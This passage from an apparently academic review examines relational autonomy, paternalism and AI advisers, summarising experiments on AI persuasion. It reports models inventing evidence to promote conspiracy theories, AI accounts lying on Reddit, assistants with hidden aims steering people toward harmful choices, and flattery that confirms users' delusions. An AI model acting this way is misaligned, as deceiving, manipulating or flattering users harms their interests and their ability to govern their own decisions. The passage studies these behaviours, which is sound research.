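Stoljar's argument is convincing for committees and courts, which have to settle questions between people who disagree, but less so for paternalism, where the question may concern only one person's life. If officials listened carefully to Rosa for an hour and then forbade her to leave work, they would have given her a fair hearing on a matter that wasn't theirs to decide. Stoljar therefore answers the charge that promoting an ideal is always disrespectful, but doesn't show when the state may impose one.

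### Khader's case against socially constitutive autonomy

In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader wants a conception of autonomy that, when used in an unjust world, limits paternalism and provides an ideal of character that helps women oppose oppression. She argues that an account does both badly if it defines autonomy as partly consisting of social conditions better than those oppressed people actually have.

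Her main example of the problem with character is Lydia, an attorney and a woman of colour. Colleagues think Lydia is more competent when she straightens her hair, wears expensive clothes and is very agreeable. Doing these things helps her career but may reinforce the expectation that women like her should do them. Refusing would express her equality but damage her career.

If autonomy consists partly in having the opportunities that bring success in Lydia's society as it is, she would follow an ideal of autonomy by taking those opportunities, and so would help subordinate herself. If it consists partly in having the opportunities of an equal society, she would follow the ideal by acting as if she already had them, and would suffer for it. In a harsher case, a woman who reports sexual harassment as if nobody would punish her may lose her job. Khader objects that to follow such an ideal, victims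 of oppression would have to harm themselves.

Defenders could answer that they are describing a condition society should provide, not a virtue Lydia should practise. Khader accepts that some accounts only describe such a condition, but says those accounts give no guidance about how to live. That is a weakness only if a theory of autonomy has to provide such guidance, so this is probably the less damaging half of her argument.

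The half about paternalism is harder to answer. If freedom from oppression is part of autonomy, oppressed people are by definition less autonomous in that respect than the people who dominate them, and so seem to have a weaker claim to make their own decisions. Coercion that forces better options on them might even appear to give them autonomy. Their losses could also be overlooked. Lydia may have come to enjoy her beauty routines, and if a reform took them away, she could still count as more autonomous under the theory because she had new options.

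Stoljar has answered that women need the freedom to defy oppressive norms, and that nobody has to force them to use it. Khader replies that some opportunities depend on coercion, since people can best avoid rubella if vaccination is compulsory. Clare Chambers has argued on similar grounds for banning breast implants, so that women could escape the expectation that they have large breasts. Mackenzie would treat self-governance and opportunity as separate dimensions of autonomy. But Khader points out that Mackenzie then has to explain why more opportunity can't make up for less self-governance.

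### What a finding of non-autonomy licenses

Humphries accepts that constitutively relational accounts are perfectionist, but thinks their perfectionism is too "thin" to worry about. Humphries answers the charge of paternalism using Oshana's concern with power. If a woman lacks autonomy because other people control her life, putting her under an official's control would not remedy that.

This argument works well against a guardian who can do as he likes, but less well against a law whose makers must answer to the people it binds, or a brief intervention that prevents a lasting loss of control. Oshana herself says that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" when people's own conduct threatens their autonomy.

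Humphries also accepts that many of us are less autonomous than we suppose, and calls this a problem for the world rather than for the theory. In an earlier conference abstract, Humphries suggests that none of us is autonomous while any member of our society lives under heteronomous relations. This would partly answer Khader's complaint about unequal standing, because the powerful would lack autonomy too. But if nobody is autonomous, we need some criterion other than autonomy to determine whose decisions to respect.

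Cossette-Lefebvre, in *Equal Societies, Autonomous Lives*, finds a possible answer in Oshana's distinction between *de jure* autonomy, a person's moral right to respect for her decisions, and *de facto* autonomy, the control she actually has. Someone can lose the control and keep the right, just as a tenant whose landlord illegally locks her out still has the right to live in her flat.

Cossette-Lefebvre recounts Stoljar's example of Jehovah's Witnesses in Nazi concentration camps. Many still lived by their religious convictions, so they were still agents and in one sense autonomous, but they lacked the options that a fully autonomous life requires. It would be absurd to conclude that this lack entitled a well-meaning guard to overrule their religious decisions for their own good.

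Khader's reasons for opposing paternalism support the same conclusion. She argues that outsiders often miss the costs that a reform imposes on oppressed people. Some of the veiled women Narayan describes, for instance, depend on income from a shrine that attracts visitors partly because the women look pure. Overruling oppressed people can also reinforce the belief that they judge badly, and it discards what they know about the problem. These reasons apply whether or not the people are autonomous. But they depend on circumstances, and Khader wants a principled barrier that would hold even when a paternalist had good information.

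A theorist could provide one by using different standards for different purposes. Narayan counts a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment or outright coercion. Her standard could limit what the state does to individuals, while Oshana's more demanding one could guide criticism of society. Khader finds such divisions ad hoc. But we already use one standard for letting people drive and a higher one for calling them good drivers, and a driver who meets only the lower standard keeps her licence.

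So judging that someone lacks autonomy doesn't by itself license interference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on feminist perspectives, Daventry (2021) and Stoljar (2024) have argued that such a judgment needn't even be disrespectful. Khader is still right about a practical danger, because some people do infer from relational theories that they needn't respect the choices of women with few options. Theorists make that inference easier if they say only that such women "lack autonomy" than if they say which kind of control the women lack and who is keeping it from them.

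### What the adviser may do in variant C

Suppose Rosa has lost her global autonomy through her habit of consulting the adviser in variant C. The adviser might reason that, since she no longer governs herself, steering her towards whatever is best for her would take nothing from her.

Steering a person because she has lost autonomy would confuse her control over her life with her right to decide. She may also still be able to make this particular decision, even if she has lost control of her life as a whole. And if being dependent enough made it permissible to steer someone, a company could gain a right to manage its customers by making its product habit-forming.

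The adviser also differs from a doctor who discovers that a patient is confused. *Autonomy, Respect and Joint Deliberation* points out that people's dealings with one another help to establish how autonomously they hold their values. Rosa's autonomy therefore depends partly on how the adviser treats her, and each time it steers her, it may further reduce the autonomy whose loss it cites as its excuse. If she became so dependent that somebody really had to decide for her, the adviser would be a poor choice because it would have caused the dependence.

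A duty to restore her independence is more appealing, especially for a company that profited from taking it away. But if the adviser refused to answer until Rosa had practised deciding alone, it would be overruling her for her own good too. Lydia's predicament is relevant because Rosa may be badly out of practice, and could make an expensive mistake about her pension if she acted as if she were already independent. If she followed an ideal of seizing whatever opportunities her society offers, she might rely on the adviser even more.

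A better model is Cossette-Lefebvre's suggestion that the Deferential Wife's choice may deserve respect even if it isn't autonomous, but that public policy should ensure she can leave without unreasonable hardship. By the same reasoning, the company owes Rosa a real opportunity to become less dependent, and she is free to turn it down. Her refusal would mean little if she had asked the adviser whether to refuse, so someone other than the adviser should probably make the offer.

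The adviser therefore gains no permission to steer her, and the duty to help her regain her independence doesn't include a right to force independence on her.

### What abstaining would respect

On the status version of the abstention argument, the gap in power alone removes Rosa's self-government. If so, she has lost it before the adviser says anything, so the adviser can't preserve it by staying silent.

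A defender of the adviser's silence could say that it respects her right to decide, which survives the loss of control, but she can exercise that right by asking for the adviser's opinion. If the defender says instead that silence protects her interests, the adviser is still acting on its own view of what is good for her, and that view will sometimes be wrong.

The control version does better. It holds that Rosa loses her self-government only when the adviser uses its advantage, so by staying silent the adviser preserves something she still has. But the difficulty returns if a rival persuader has already talked her into leaving work. On this version, she didn't govern herself when she made that decision, so it isn't clear why respect for her self-government should stop her own adviser from talking her out of it. The natural answer is that she still has a right to make up her own mind, which,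 again, the gap in ability hasn't removed.

Abstaining can also be paternalistic in its motive. Suppose Rosa asks what the adviser thinks, and it declines to answer to protect her autonomy. If she is autonomous enough for her decisions to deserve respect, her decision to ask for an opinion seems to deserve it too. A defender of abstaining can fairly reply that declining isn't coercion, since a surgeon who won't operate forces nothing on the patient. But a surgeon who refused to discuss an operation because he thought the patient couldn't help agreeing would still be treating her as someone who can't be trusted to discuss it.

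The difficulty grows with the number of people affected. If everyone within reach of a vastly superior persuader lacks autonomy, almost every adult will lack it once such systems are common. A government that thought only autonomy protects people from paternalism could then overrule its citizens about anything, including which advisers they may consult. To prevent this, defenders of abstention need a right that people keep however large the gap in persuasive ability becomes. They would then have to say which kinds of persuasion violate that right, and they couldn't determine that from the size of the gap.

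## Experiments on AI persuasion and on deference to AI

The abstention argument starts from the prediction that some AI systems will be vastly better than any human at changing people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how far this has already come true. They ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants.

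In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten proposals about British policy. They then discussed the proposal by text with a human or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

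Some of the human persuaders were ordinary online workers, and others had come top in a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the ordinary workers could win prizes of up to £1,000.

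| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people, compared with the control chat | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI therefore moved people by about 13 points and beat every human group, but it is less clear that its advantage is vast. In the earlier example of a hundred decisions, a vastly superior persuader won 45 of the 50 cases in which it disagreed with the woman. In these experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. At 48%, the AI would win 24 of the 50 disagreements. The woman's decisions would then match the AI's aim in 74 cases and her own prior values in 76, so either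 would predict her decisions about equally well. With a human who won 34% of the disagreements, her decisions would match the human's aim in 67 cases and her prior values in 83.

This comparison probably makes the AI look more persuasive than it is, because some participants would have changed sides without any persuasion, and agreeing with a proposal in a questionnaire doesn't commit anyone to anything. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. But Rosa talks to her adviser all the time, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect.

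The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to either an AI or a canvasser whose firm had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they did with it.

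An AI's effect on what people think may be a poor guide to its effect on what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the rate at which people signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. This doesn't show that people signed petitions they disagreed with, but it does mean that attitude scores can't be used to judge whether people's actions express their values, which matters in many accounts of autonomy.

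### Speed and volume

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited the debaters back to test whether they could catch up by learning from the AI. Forty-three of them received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said at any point. After two four-hour sessions, they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but they were not significantly more persuasive.

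Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies worked much better. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, whereas the AI had written 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

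The slower AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation between group averages, and it has several possible explanations. One is that people treat a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case, in which case the AI benefits from a shortcut in their reasoning. Another is that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, in which case the AI has helped her to reason.

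The tie is a problem for the abstention argument, which assumes that an AI with a vast advantage can't persuade anyone without using that advantage. The restricted AI still persuaded people about as well as a coached debater. A future system might have an advantage that doesn't depend on how much it says, such as a much better understanding of the person it is talking to, and a word limit would do less to remove that advantage.

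### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the same models as the researchers, so if these models are superhumanly persuasive, we should be able to see the results. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts the experimental findings but finds no evidence of superhuman persuasion in ordinary life.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) estimates that AI is more persuasive than the median human but less persuasive than the median professional. This estimate is lower than the experiments suggest, partly because Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and moving mass audiences. Linch also relies more on the apparent lack of real-world effects than on experiments in contrived settings,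 and gives the donation result less weight because the canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound. That objection is fair, since people may give 20 pence for reasons that wouldn't move them to give £200.

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the hard part of persuasion is getting people's attention. Simon's evidence that AI can persuade comes largely from a 2025 paper in *Science* by Hackenburg and others, in which conversations with 19 models shifted the views of more than 42,000 British participants by about 10 points on average. But the researchers had paid those people to take part. Simon also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Saving a quarter to a half would be welcome to a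 campaign but wouldn't transform politics.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues largely agree. They note that a 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that messages differ far more in how often people see them than in how persuasive they are.

Linch describes a field experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly posted comments by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds, whereas the same model ranked at only about the 78th when OpenAI had contractors rate its written arguments. The Zurich accounts also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. However, people on this forum had already agreed to read opposing arguments, so the AI didn't have to win their attention.

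Rosa's adviser doesn't have to win her attention either. Scarce attention protects people from a persuader they don't want to talk to, but it doesn't protect someone who starts the conversation and expects to act on the answer. So the lack of visible effects on elections is good evidence against the more dramatic predictions about mass persuasion, but weak evidence about what an adviser can do to the people who rely on it.

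### Persuading people of false claims

The control version of the abstention argument assumes that a persuader can bring people to any conclusion it chooses. If AI could persuade people only of true claims, its success would also depend on the facts. Early results were encouraging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed them with GPT-4 Turbo, which used evidence against each person's particular theory, and their belief fell by about 20%.

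But the same method can also promote conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, the revised version of the conspiracy study mentioned earlier. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. Automated fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false.

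The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. The model raised belief by 13.6 points on a 0-to-100 scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between these effects was not statistically significant. The ordinary version produced almost the same results, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9.

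One participant thought it 49% likely that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. This rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. Most people's beliefs changed much less, but corrections generally worked, and in the first experiment they left participants believing the theory less than they had at the start. This is encouraging about false beliefs but less reassuring about control, because the correction was another conversation with an AI that had an aim, and people's beliefs again shifted towards that aim.

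Armstrong's test is whether an AI working under some condition could make anybody believe anything. Average changes of 12 or 13 points among people who were undecided fall far short of that. AI also moved some people more easily than others. Across all four experiments, the estimated gap in belief between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable quarter.

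The third experiment tested a condition of the kind Armstrong had in mind by telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. GPT-4o still lowered belief by about 11 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 points when it argued for one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't do so, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. The restriction didn't eliminate the rise in belief, because true statements can mislead through selection and emphasis, as Mitchell and Douglas's politician showed.

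The last experiment compared four newer models, all of which were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when the researchers told them to promote a theory. Given the same instruction, GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only 21% of conversations and argued against it in 63%, and belief fell by 14 points. In the earlier calculation about Rosa, an adviser's choice of side was evidence because the adviser usually took the true side. GPT-5.2 seems to be an adviser of this kind, at least about conspiracy theories, while the other three took whichever side they were given.

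People had little chance of telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the experiments on British policy, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind. Pushing a model to persuade may also make it less accurate. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*, the chatbots in the *Science* paper that gave the most information also made the most inaccurate claims.

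Truth had some advantages in the conspiracy experiments. In the first, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the last, people also wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory changed what people were willing to post much more than arguments for it did, even where both changed private belief by similar amounts. Perhaps people check their beliefs more carefully when they expect to answer for them in public, which would fit Westlund's view that answering to others helps a person govern her commitments. But they may simply have worried about their reputations.

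### Why people argue back less with an AI

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and a colleague, Jung, on how people behave when they think they are talking to an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some of them that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies, and the researchers had instructed it to argue for the opposite of each participant's initial position.

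The model and its task were the same in both groups, so any difference between the groups came from what participants believed about their partner. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said that an AI can't genuinely hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance. They saw little point in trying to change its mind, so they defended their own view less.

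The belief that AI won't change its answer when challenged is sometimes accurate. MIT Sloan reports a study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants questioned a language model's answer to a business problem. The harder they challenged the answer, the harder the model defended it. Other assistants change their answers at the first objection, so the belief is a poor general rule about AI, but it affects how people behave even when it is false.

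Studies differ on how much it matters whether people think their partner is an AI. In a debate experiment described in the magazine Reason, people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. The researchers suggested that losing to a machine might hurt people's pride less. But participants were guessing what their opponent was, and usually guessed correctly, so something about the AI's arguments might have made those arguments both easier to recognise and more persuasive. By contrast, in a study covered in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, talking to an AI reduced belief whether or not people recognised it as one. Conspiracy theories involve more factual evidence than the best time to exercise, so people may have less room to argue back in the way Tomaino studied.

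According to Stanford (2025), Tormala, Lu and their colleagues found that people were more open to opposing views they thought came from an AI, and came to see the other side as slightly more reasonable. People who argue less may be listening properly for the first time, or they may have stopped checking what they hear. An experiment could distinguish these by varying both the quality of the arguments and whether the partner is labeled as an AI or a human. If the AI label makes good arguments more persuasive but not bad ones, people have become more responsive to reasons. If it makes bad arguments more persuasive by the same amount, they have become less critical. Tormala says the research takes no position on whether the information is accurate.

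Tomaino's experiments bear most directly on self-governance among Mackenzie's dimensions of autonomy, because arguing back is one way to reflect critically on what you hear. They don't measure answerability, since a woman who thinks it pointless to argue with a chatbot may still feel that she owes her sister an explanation. They also don't show whether years of talking with a chatbot she thinks she can't persuade would make her less willing to argue with anyone else.

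People may also argue back less with an AI even when they don't know it is one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given their participants less opportunity to evaluate its claims and think of replies. If so, an assistant discourages objections both by being openly an AI and by writing at full speed.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when an assistant's aim conflicts with the interests of the person it advises. They gave 233 participants hypothetical decisions about purchases or about emotional problems such as conflicts with other people. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant.

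One group of participants had a neutral assistant whose task was to benefit them. A second group's assistant had a hidden aim of steering them to a harmful option, and a third group's had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt. In the financial decisions, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative assistant that had no list of tactics, compared with 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%.

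The tactics had no detectable effect on how often people switched, so Rosa's adviser in variant B may not need its careful timing. A capable assistant given only the goal of leading her to a certain conclusion might do nearly as well, and anyone looking for suspicious techniques would find fewer.

People with the neutral assistant also often made worse choices. In the financial decisions, 28.3% of cases moved to a harmful option, almost as many as the 31.7% that moved to the best one. An assistant can evidently mislead people unintentionally. The manipulative assistants differed in that they hardly ever led anyone to the best option.

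Freedom from manipulation is one of Mackenzie's conditions for self-determination, and the researchers deliberately removed it for two of the three groups. They mostly measured the competence side of self-governance, by testing whether people could still recognise the best option. They didn't measure authenticity, because they had decided beforehand which option was best. A participant who sincerely preferred to vent her feelings, for example, would count as having chosen badly. The study also did not show whether people would choose the same way with their own money.

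The experiment addressed self-authorization only through self-esteem, which it treated as a background trait. People with lower self-esteem were somewhat more likely to switch to harmful financial options, which suggests that those who already doubt their judgment are easier to steer. But the experiment couldn't show whether an assistant makes people doubt their judgment, as the physician's wife came to doubt hers.

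### Flattery and dependence in real conversations

Most people who take advice from an AI choose the topic themselves and come back when they want more. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations of this kind, using AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a single week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

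"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic or her actions don't fit her values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what somebody really values, the researchers mainly looked for conversations that could cause these problems. In severe cases, an assistant might confirm a delusion, or a user might let it make her moral judgments or many of her decisions.

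Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those on software.

Flattery was the main way conversations distorted people's view of reality. The assistant seldom made up false information. More often it agreed emphatically with what a user already suspected, for example that colleagues and government agencies were conspiring to persecute her, and the user then built further suspicions on its agreement. The user supplied the conclusion, so this doesn't fit the abstention argument's picture of a persuader pursuing its own conclusion. An assistant that never tried to change anyone's mind could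 do the same harm.

The clearest cases of dependence resemble Rosa in variant C, who consults her adviser before every serious decision. Some users asked what to say at each step of a romance and sent the assistant's words unchanged. In the most extreme cases, people asked whether they should eat or shower first, or called the assistant "Master" and sought its permission for ordinary decisions. Conversations with signs of dependence, or with users who treated the assistant as an authority, were more likely to have the potential to disempower the user. That doesn't show that one caused the other, because people in a crisis may both rely on an assistant more and judge less well.

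Training could encourage this behaviour if users like it. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower received more approval than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgment, and used the preference model to select among the assistant's answers. Selecting more strongly did not much change the share of disempowering answers.

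In Mackenzie's terms, the study covers self-governance fairly broadly. Handing over value judgments and sending messages that don't express one's values are failures of authenticity. The signs of dependence and submission bear on self-authorization because they show people treating their own judgment as not worth consulting. The study provides little information about self-determination, such as whether users had other people to ask or what power Anthropic had over them. Its definition of disempowerment also includes honest mistakes, which needn't involve any loss of autonomy.

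Two limitations matter especially for Rosa. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether someone's judgment got worse over a year. They also defined disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities. A woman who could no longer decide anything alone, but whose assistant always told her the truth and acted on her values, wouldn't count as disempowered. On Meyers's account, which treats autonomy as a set of skills, she might have lost much of her autonomy.

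### Whether feeling autonomous is evidence of autonomy

Some psychologists treat autonomy as something close to a feeling, which would make it much easier to study because researchers could ask people how autonomous they feel. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analyses Reddit discussions about turning to AI for emotional support, using a theory on which autonomy is a basic psychological need alongside competence and closeness to others. The paper links this need to reflection on moral, existential and spiritual questions. It helps explain why people value these conversations, and it also records their worries about dependence. But a conversation might satisfy someone deeply without supporting her autonomy, for example if she discussed the meaning of her life with an assistant that supplied all the answers.

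People's other judgments about AI give reason to doubt such reports. In the financial decisions that Sabour and colleagues studied, 97.5% of people with the neutral assistant found it helpful, as did 86.8% of those with the plain manipulative one. If a user was equally likely to have had either assistant, her saying that it was helpful raises the probability that it was neutral from 50% to only 53%. In the emotional decisions, where the figures were 87.1% and 86.4%, the probability stays at about 50%. Finding an assistant helpful isn't the same as feeling autonomous, but a person who doesn't notice that an assistant is working against her is unlikely to notice that it has reduced her autonomy.

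Suspicion was more informative. In the financial decisions, 13.2% of people with the plain manipulative assistant mentioned signs of a hidden motive, while nobody with the neutral one did. The researchers hadn't asked about this directly, so others may have been suspicious without saying so. Still, a complaint was good evidence that something was wrong, though the absence of one meant very little.

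The case for counting feelings is stronger for self-authorization, because that dimension includes regarding oneself as an authority on one's own life. If Rosa says she no longer trusts herself to decide anything, that is direct evidence that she has lost some self-authorization. But feeling authoritative doesn't show that someone has self-authorization, because Mackenzie requires self-trust to be appropriate. For example, some users in Sharma and colleagues' study believed they were prophets or divine beings, and the assistant told them they were right. They would presumably have reported a very strong sense of their own authority.

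Regret can show that a person no longer recognises an action as hers. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had written, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition. Their regret is close to the alienation in Christman's test, and it appeared soon after they had acted. Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and went on believing them. In the sample with ratings, users rated such conversations more favourably than average.

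## What would make an AI adviser's influence support autonomy

Some Claude users who sent messages Claude had written came to feel that the words weren't theirs. But people also ask friends what to write to a difficult brother or an ex-husband, and a good friend can leave them better able to speak for themselves. Whether an AI can support autonomy as such a friend does depends partly on what relationships contribute to autonomy. On a causally relational account, anything that strengthens a person's ability to reflect helps, so an AI can qualify as easily as a teacher or a diary. If autonomy consists partly in recognition by others, an AI qualifies only if it can recognise somebody, which is much harder to show.

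### Help with a decision

Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, argue that machines can belong to the network of relations that supports a person's autonomy, but should not replace the people in it. They begin with decision theory, which describes a choice as a table whose rows are the available actions and whose columns are the ways the world might turn out. The chooser gives each column a probability and the outcome in each cell a utility, a number for how much she wants it. She then follows a rule, usually to pick the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

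In their example, a woman is choosing health insurance for the next ten years:

| | Health problems (20%) | No health problems (80%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium insurance | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Basic insurance | 4 | 5 | 4.8 |
| No insurance | 0 | 10 | 8.0 |

She goes without insurance. On an individualistic view, her choice is autonomous because she filled in the table herself. Kempt and colleagues reply that nobody fills it in alone, since family and experience have already shaped her numbers. People who try also do it badly, because they overweight immediate expenses and misjudge small risks. A doctor could correct her probabilities, old friends could remind her how she copes with risk, and a program could illustrate the risks clearly. On their view, this help supports her autonomy if the finished table represents her values and beliefs better than the one she started with.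 They think manipulation is different because it removes options or changes the payoffs with rewards and penalties.

A skilled persuader can change her choice while leaving her the same three options and without paying or threatening her. Suppose it convinces her that her chance of health problems is 60%. Premium insurance now scores 4.8, basic 4.4 and none 4.0, so she buys the most expensive plan. Or suppose it leaves the probabilities alone and dwells on the anxiety of being uninsured, until staying healthy without insurance is worth only 5 to her instead of 10. Going without then scores 4.0, and she buys the basic plan. An honest doctor might change her numbers in the same way, so distinguishing the doctor from the persuader depends on requiring that the table represent her own values. But a persuader who can manufacture endorsement can also change the values she would check the table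 against.

Kempt and colleagues think machines can help with more than calculation. They imagine a pregnant young woman in a very conservative community who is inclined to have an abortion, but can't mention it to her family or most of her friends without risking their contempt. A chatbot lets her think about what she wants, plan her finances and find out about clinics and safety. It gives her what they call a reflective moment, in which she can tell her own preferences apart from the expectations of the people around her.

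However, they argue that a machine's advice is never a judgment of a user's character, because the machine responds by matching her to patterns in its data. It has no interests of its own, and nobody can sensibly blame it for a mistake. They conclude that we "should not automate our relations", though relational autonomy can benefit from automation elsewhere.

The point about patterns is the weaker reason, because doctors also generalise from other patients and can still do the one in front of them a lot of good. The point about blame is stronger, because a friend who expects to face the woman afterwards has a reason to be careful. The example also assumes that the chatbot has no aim of its own. If the woman's church ran it, an equally patient, private conversation could lead her back to the views she was trying to examine.

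### Feedback about oneself

An adviser can also change how a person sees herself. Leuenberger, in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, summarises the argument of *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), an article about apps that offer friendship or romance on demand. A woman may come to believe she is funny because people laugh at her jokes, or stubborn because they call her that. An AI companion can have the same effect. The conversation stays focused on the user, so it can prompt reflection much as a diary does. She can tell the companion things that would embarrass her or bore a friend, and try out sides of herself she would hide from other people.

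But companions are very agreeable. If a user is cruel to one, it seldom gets angry or defends itself, so she may not notice that she has been cruel. It also knows only what she tells it, which makes it a poor judge of whether she is deceiving herself. Rosa's sister can point out that Rosa said the same thing about her last job, but an adviser that has heard only Rosa's version can't. It could if it read her letters and bank statements, but that access would also give it more power over her.

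Leuenberger recommends letting users adjust how agreeable a companion is. This would suit people who would happily pay a strict coach, but those who most need contradicting are probably the least likely to ask for it. Users are also less challenged by disagreement they can switch off than they would be by a sister's.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, in *The Code That Binds Us*, describe the same problem as a lack of friction. They base a minimum standard for relationships with AI assistants on the values that make human relationships appropriate: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. From these values they derive four kinds of risk. An assistant may harm people directly, limit their personal growth, exploit their emotional dependence, or let them rely on it for practical things without any commitment to meeting their needs.

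A lack of friction with an AI can put a user's personal growth at risk. One user of the companion app Replika was pleased not to have to deal with a partner's family, children or friends. Someone who gets used to this may expect the same from people, or stop questioning her own assumptions because the AI never challenges them. Commercial incentives make the risk worse, since a developer can measure what users click on or rate highly more easily than what they would want after careful thought.

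*The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) focuses more on assistants that act before a person has made up her mind. It discusses how this could happen in the things she produces, the situations she acts in, and her relation to her own desires. An assistant that drafts her replies and plans her day takes over small decisions through which she would have found out what she wanted. If it is rewarded for predicting her well, it may hold her to her existing preferences and make it harder for her to notice that they have changed. If it is rewarded for keeping her attention, it may try to awaken new desires in her.

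An assistant can avoid interfering with someone's sense that the future is open by asking her before it acts on a prediction about her. Schiller and colleagues also suggest that the better an assistant predicts her, the more it interferes with that sense, but this goes too far. Rosa's sister can predict what Rosa will order in a restaurant, and Rosa loses nothing unless her sister orders for her before she has seen the menu.

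They also argue that human assistants have their own position in the world, whereas an AI assistant takes up the user's. The concern behind the abstention argument is that a persuader will impose its own conclusion on people. A companion without a point of view would have the opposite fault, because it couldn't show a person how she looks from the outside.

### What an adviser lacks and what it can do

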